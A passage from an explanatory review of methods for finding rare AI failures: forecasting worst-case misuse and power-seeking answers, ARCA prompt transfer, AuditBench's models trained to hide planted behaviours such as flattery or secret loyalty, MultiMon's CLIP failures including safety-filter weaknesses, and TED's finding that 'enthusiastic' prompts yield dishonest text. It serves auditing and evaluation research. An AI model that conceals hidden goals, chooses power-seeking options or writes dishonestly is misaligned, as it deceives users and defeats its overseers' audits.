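where a and b are constants. This is a straight line, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the worst score. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it.

When they used 900 queries to forecast the chance of failure on the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since it could mean a 50 percent chance of failure on the worst query instead of 5 percent. But underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

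They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

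The method assumes that future queries resemble the sampled ones, which will sometimes be false because attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. The researchers also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while real deployments can involve far larger increases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach that works through an API, and likewise claims accuracy only in the range where direct sampling could confirm it.

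Knowing how often a rare failure occurs doesn't provide typical examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of producing such examples on a small model, using a billion of its responses as a reference. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples. Training it on genuine examples eventually worked better, but took about a million runs of the model to catch up. No method produced representative examples with little compute, even for behaviours as simple as using a certain word.

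### Auditing without the weights

ARCA can't search most commercial models directly, so its use there depends on whether prompts found on one model also work on another. To measure this, the researchers took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 had completed with toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3. GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts, the identical comment for 4, and something toxic for 21.

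This is decent evidence that the two models continue odd prompts in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 inherits specific failures, because the experiment did not require the prompts themselves to be polite. Most of the GPT-2 prompts in the paper's random sample contain insults or swear words, and the test had no comparison group of other rude prompts.

White-box access also isn't always an advantage when an AI agent runs the audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was trained not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, it identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied inputs, raised this to 58.0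 percent and needed no access to the weights.

Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. With these tools, average success on those models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One such tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the agent's overall success to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the agent used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion.

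None of these tools uses gradients to search for inputs, so the benchmark doesn't directly test ARCA's approach. The agent also has to work out what the unwanted behaviour is, whereas ARCA needs someone to specify it first.

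## Finding failures where two measures of meaning disagree (MultiMon and TED)

MultiMon, from Tong and colleagues, needs only a large collection of ordinary sentences, whereas ARCA needs a formula. It looks for cases where a system treats two inputs with different meanings as the same, which the researchers call erroneous agreement. If a system produces the same picture for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", as in the earlier example, an evaluator knows there is an error without needing a correct picture for comparison.

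The evaluator doesn't need the generator's pictures either, because it can find the problem by comparing the two sentences' CLIP embeddings. This comparison is fast, whereas some models in the study took over a minute to produce one output.

### Scrape, categorise, generate

MultiMon first compares every pair of sentences in the collection. It keeps a pair only if the sentences' cosine similarity under DistilRoBERTa is below 0.7, which suggests that their meanings differ. It then takes the 150 of these pairs with the highest similarity under CLIP.

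As an invented example, suppose CLIP gives the sentences about cups a similarity of 0.95 and DistilRoBERTa gives them 0.60. The pair passes the test and ranks near the top. CLIP might also give "a nice house" and "a lovely house" 0.95, but DistilRoBERTa might give them 0.90, so MultiMon would drop them. The researchers set the limit low to keep out near-duplicates like these, although it also excludes many pairs that do differ in meaning. Enough pairs remain because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of sentences. About 617,000 photo captions from the MS-COCO dataset yielded 2.1 million cases of erroneous agreement, far more than would fit in a language model's prompt.

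In the second step, a language model reads the 150 pairs and lists the general types of failure it finds. MultiMon prompts the model for descriptions specific enough that someone could reliably produce new examples from them. From pairs like the one about cups, GPT-4 wrote that the encoder may not distinguish "few", "some" and "many".

In the third step, a language model writes new pairs that fit one of these descriptions. The researchers usually asked for 82 pairs per description and counted a pair as successful if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. An ARCA search ends with a single prompt and its output, but the language model can write any number of test cases from a MultiMon description.

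### What MultiMon found in CLIP

GPT-4 described 14 systematic failures, Claude v1.3 described 11 and GPT-3.5 described 8. The table shows some of GPT-4's, each with a pair GPT-4 wrote and the percentage of new pairs that succeeded.

| Failure | Example pair | Successful pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers | a bowl with many apples / few apples | 98.7 |
| Swapped roles | a lion hunting a gazelle / a gazelle hunting a lion | 91.5 |
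| Presence and absence | a sky with clouds / without clouds | 91.5 |
| Spatial relations | a cat on top of a car / underneath a car | 89.6 |
| Numbers | a painting with six birds / eleven birds | 72.0 |
| Actions and states | a car driving down the road / parked at the side | 41.5 |

The lowest rate was 1.2 percent, for homonyms (words with several meanings). But when Claude wrote the pairs from the same description, 51.1 percent succeeded, so GPT-4 may have written poor examples. The choice of model mattered even more for quantifiers, where GPT-3.5's pairs never passed the threshold. These results support the researchers' claim that MultiMon will improve as language models do.

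The counts of 14, 11 and 8 are weaker support for that claim, because they depend on how finely each model divides its list of failures. GPT-4 listed "negation" separately from "absence vs presence", and its "subtle differences" could cover almost anything. The researchers also matched Claude's description of trouble with metaphorical language to GPT-4's entry on homonyms. On the five failures that all three models found, 83.3 percent of the pairs generated from Claude's descriptions were successful, compared with 80.2 percent for GPT-4's and 69.5 percent for GPT-3.5's.

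GPT-4 could have learned of some of these failures from its training data, since earlier researchers had shown that CLIP often ignores word order. To test this, Tong and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to list failures without showing it the scraped pairs. It listed only 2 of the 14, homonyms and subtle differences, and on average 29.3 percent of the new pairs it generated for these were successful. MultiMon therefore needs the scraped pairs, so the corpus limits what it can find. For example, confusion about past, present and future turned up only with MS-COCO, and confusion about numbers only with SNLI, a collection of sentences for testing logical inference.

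### From similar embeddings to wrong pictures

Two of the researchers then checked actual pictures for 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that started with random caption pairs but was otherwise the same. For each pair, they picked one of four generators at random (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney 5.1). An annotator saw one picture with both sentences and chose the sentence that matched it, or "neither". A pair counted as a failure if an annotator chose the wrong sentence or "neither" for either of its pictures. The annotators didn't know which system a pair came from.

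MultiMon's pairs failed 80 percent of the time, compared with 20.5 percent for the baseline's pairs, but the task was also harder for MultiMon's pairs because their sentences often differ by a single word. Someone who guesses between two identical pictures will get at least one wrong three times out of four. Counting that as a failure is fair when the pictures should have differed, but the annotators thought that about 9 percent of MultiMon's pairs described the same picture, and a wrong guess on those pairs doesn't show an error by the generator.

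A pair that passes the CLIP threshold doesn't always produce a visibly wrong picture, because a generator can still use a small difference between two embeddings. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.88 from these same labels, because the failure rate jumped to about 65 percent there.

MultiMon also misses some kinds of error. If an image generator draws hands with six fingers, the fault may lie in the part that produces the image, and the text embeddings won't reveal it. If CLIP encodes a sentence wrongly, MultiMon won't find the error unless the corpus contains another sentence with nearly the same CLIP embedding. And if DistilRoBERTa also fails to encode the difference between those two sentences, MultiMon discards the pair as a duplicate.

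### Steering the search towards self-driving

Because a developer may care about only one use of a system, Tong and colleagues tried two ways of focusing MultiMon on self-driving. In the first, GPT-3.5 kept only the scraped pairs whose difference matters for self-driving. MultiMon then found five systematic failures, four of which gave successful pairs more than 95 percent of the time. One was a failure to distinguish a car that follows a truck closely from one that keeps a safe distance.

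The second way was to keep the original descriptions and ask for new pairs about self-driving. Of these pairs, 74.6 percent were successful and 95.0 percent were relevant, according to GPT-3.5. The same approach also worked for *Pokémon Go*, a game that came out after both corpora, but a smaller share of the pairs (66.9 percent) were successful.

The researchers showed that generators produce wrong pictures and videos of traffic, such as a car running a red light. They didn't test a self-driving system, but such errors would matter to a developer who trains or tests one on generated scenes. They also used MultiMon's patterns to find weaknesses in Midjourney's safety filter, and reported them to the company before publishing.

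### One component in many products

The same prompts failed on every image, video and 3D generator the researchers first tried, probably because all of them used CLIP. Tong and colleagues compare this to algorithmic monoculture, where models with similar algorithms or training data make the same errors. Faults in a shared component are also hard to fix later, because even if someone repaired CLIP, developers would have to retrain most of the generators that depend on it. The researchers conclude that components like CLIP need stricter testing before release than a single product does.

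To see whether the failures depended on CLIP, the researchers tried prompts from their figures on two generators with other text encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses Google's T5, failed 70.8 percent of the time, and DALL-E 3 failed 69.3 percent. This is encouraging evidence that the failures transfer, but it comes from only 27 prompts, which the researchers had already chosen to illustrate failures. Neither percentage matches a whole number of prompts out of 27, so they may have scored several pictures per prompt or left out some prompts. A few prompts, such as "a plane flying below the sky", have no obvious correct picture.

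If the result holds up, CLIP isn't the only cause. Tong and colleagues suspect gaps in the data used to train all such encoders. If they are right, using a greater variety of encoders would help less than the monoculture argument implies. But the encoders don't share every fault. When the researchers ran MultiMon on T5 from scratch, they found eight systematic failures, including one they did not see in CLIP, a confusion between "he" and "they".

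### Negation, counting and position in newer generators

Image generators still handle negation badly. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-weight configurations on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Nine did worse on prompts with a single negated condition than on prompts with a single positive one. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0 percent for positive prompts to 31.3 percent for negated ones, although any colour except the one named would have been correct. Accuracy on distance between objects barely changed (45.8 and 43.2 percent).

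Elfatairy and colleagues also ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, and Stable Diffusion's overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. The two runs used slightly different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing CLIP. Still, the result fits Tong and colleagues' warning that repairing the embeddings wouldn't be enough.

Commercial generators do somewhat better. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, measured how clearly a thing appeared when a prompt asked for it and subtracted how clearly it appeared when a prompt excluded it. A perfect generator would score 1. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09, and three open-weight models scored below 0.04. The scoring models understate the generators' performance, since people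 counted more clean successes than the automatic score did. But people still saw the excluded thing in 87.3 percent of the pictures they checked from two of the open-weight models.

Image generators have improved much more on simple requests about number and position. On GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts, the generator in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) scored 0.85 for position, compared with 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and Qwen-Image scored 0.89 for counting. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors. In an audit for *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 disagreed with GenEval's automatic scorer on 35 of 41 cases that the scorer had marked as counting failures.

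The best image generators still fail on many harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collected 801 prompts designed to be as difficult as possible, such as one for an image of 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator overall, met every requirement in 17.1 percent of the tasks on quantity and precision and 11.2 percent of those on space and 3D. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code, did so in 40.8 and 26.7 percent.

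Scores fall further when conditions are combined. In Elfatairy and colleagues' test, the best score fell from 76.3 percent with one condition to 8.4 percent with four. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025) blame captions that rarely mention what a picture lacks and architectures poorly suited to counting and logic. They argue that scaling up the models alone won't solve the problem. Their argument is more convincing for negation than for position, given how much the GenEval scores have risen.

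### From sentences to concepts

TED (thesaurus error detector) looks for disagreements about words instead of sentences. In the TED paper, Jones and colleagues study words such as "enthusiastic" or "witty" that people add to a request to change the style of the model's writing. They build one thesaurus that records which words have similar effects on the writing and another that records which words people expect to have similar effects.

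To represent a word's effect, TED starts with a plain request, such as "write an article about cats", and the article that the model writes when asked for an enthusiastic one. It then computes

$$e_{\text{op}}(w) = \nabla_{e(x_\varnothing)} \log p(o_w \mid x_\varnothing),$$

where x∅ is the plain request, e(x∅) is the embedding of one of its tokens, and o_w is the enthusiastic article. The gradient gives the direction in which to nudge that embedding so that the plain request becomes more likely to produce the enthusiastic article. TED averages it over 100 requests. If the gradients for two words point almost the same way, the words have similar effects. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to call two words similar, and one below −0.5 to call them dissimilar. TED therefore needs white-box access.

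For the second thesaurus, ten paid annotators judged 1,260 of the 27,084 possible pairs. These were the pairs that the first thesaurus had marked as similar or dissimilar, and so the only ones on which the two could disagree. Three annotators judged each pair, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. The researchers also built a cheaper version from GPT-4's judgements.

An unexpected side effect is a pair of words that are similar for the model but not for people. An inadequate update is the reverse. For example, asking for a "thorough" text might not make it more "detailed". To test a predicted disagreement, the researchers had the model answer 100 requests with and without the first word, and GPT-4 judged which answer fitted the second word better.

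When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text, GPT-4 judged it more "dishonest" than the plain version 97 percent of the time. In one article, the model wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had made a breakthrough by finding water vapour on Mars. GPT-4 only compared two texts each time, so the figure doesn't mean that 97 percent of the articles were dishonest. The requests also told the model to make the text "maximally" enthusiastic, which few users would do. The pairing of "enthusiastic" with "dishonest" came from the version of TED that used GPT-4's expectations, which also flagged unsurprising pairs, such as "brief" texts that came out "terse".

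The baseline used only the second thesaurus, so it picked word pairs without information about the model. The table shows results for writing requests and the annotators' thesaurus, as the average percentage of tests in which the predicted failure occurred.

| Failure | Model | TED | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected side effect | Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 48.1 |
| Unexpected side effect | Mistral 7B | 66.5 | 36.6 |
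| Inadequate update | Llama 3 8B | 28.0 | 12.2 |
| Inadequate update | Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 6.6 |

The gradients clearly help find side effects. For inadequate updates, TED also beat the baseline, but its predictions were usually wrong. For example, it predicted that asking Llama for "evidence-based" text wouldn't make the text more "formal", but the text became more formal 90 percent of the time. The Llama figure for inadequate updates comes from only three word pairs.

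The researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three annotators on 200 examples. GPT-4 matched the majority 84 percent of the time, and individual annotators matched it 91 percent of the time. When all three annotators agreed, GPT-4 agreed with them 97 percent of the time. But the examples came from only two word pairs, and the annotators saw the predicted failure in 97 percent of the examples. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how often GPT-4 reports a failure that isn't there.

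Jones and colleagues' warning about relying on AI feedback alone is relevant to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model edits its own answers to fit written principles and then learns from the edits. When Mistral edited answers to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, GPT-4 judged the edited answers more "manipulative" 85 percent of the time.

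GPT-4 detected these side effects once the researchers asked about them, so AI judges may be able to catch them when given the right question. Knowing what to ask is harder, and TED can suggest it. A developer who learns that the word "enthusiastic" also makes outputs less honest can have a judge check for honesty too, or try a word such as "energetic" instead.
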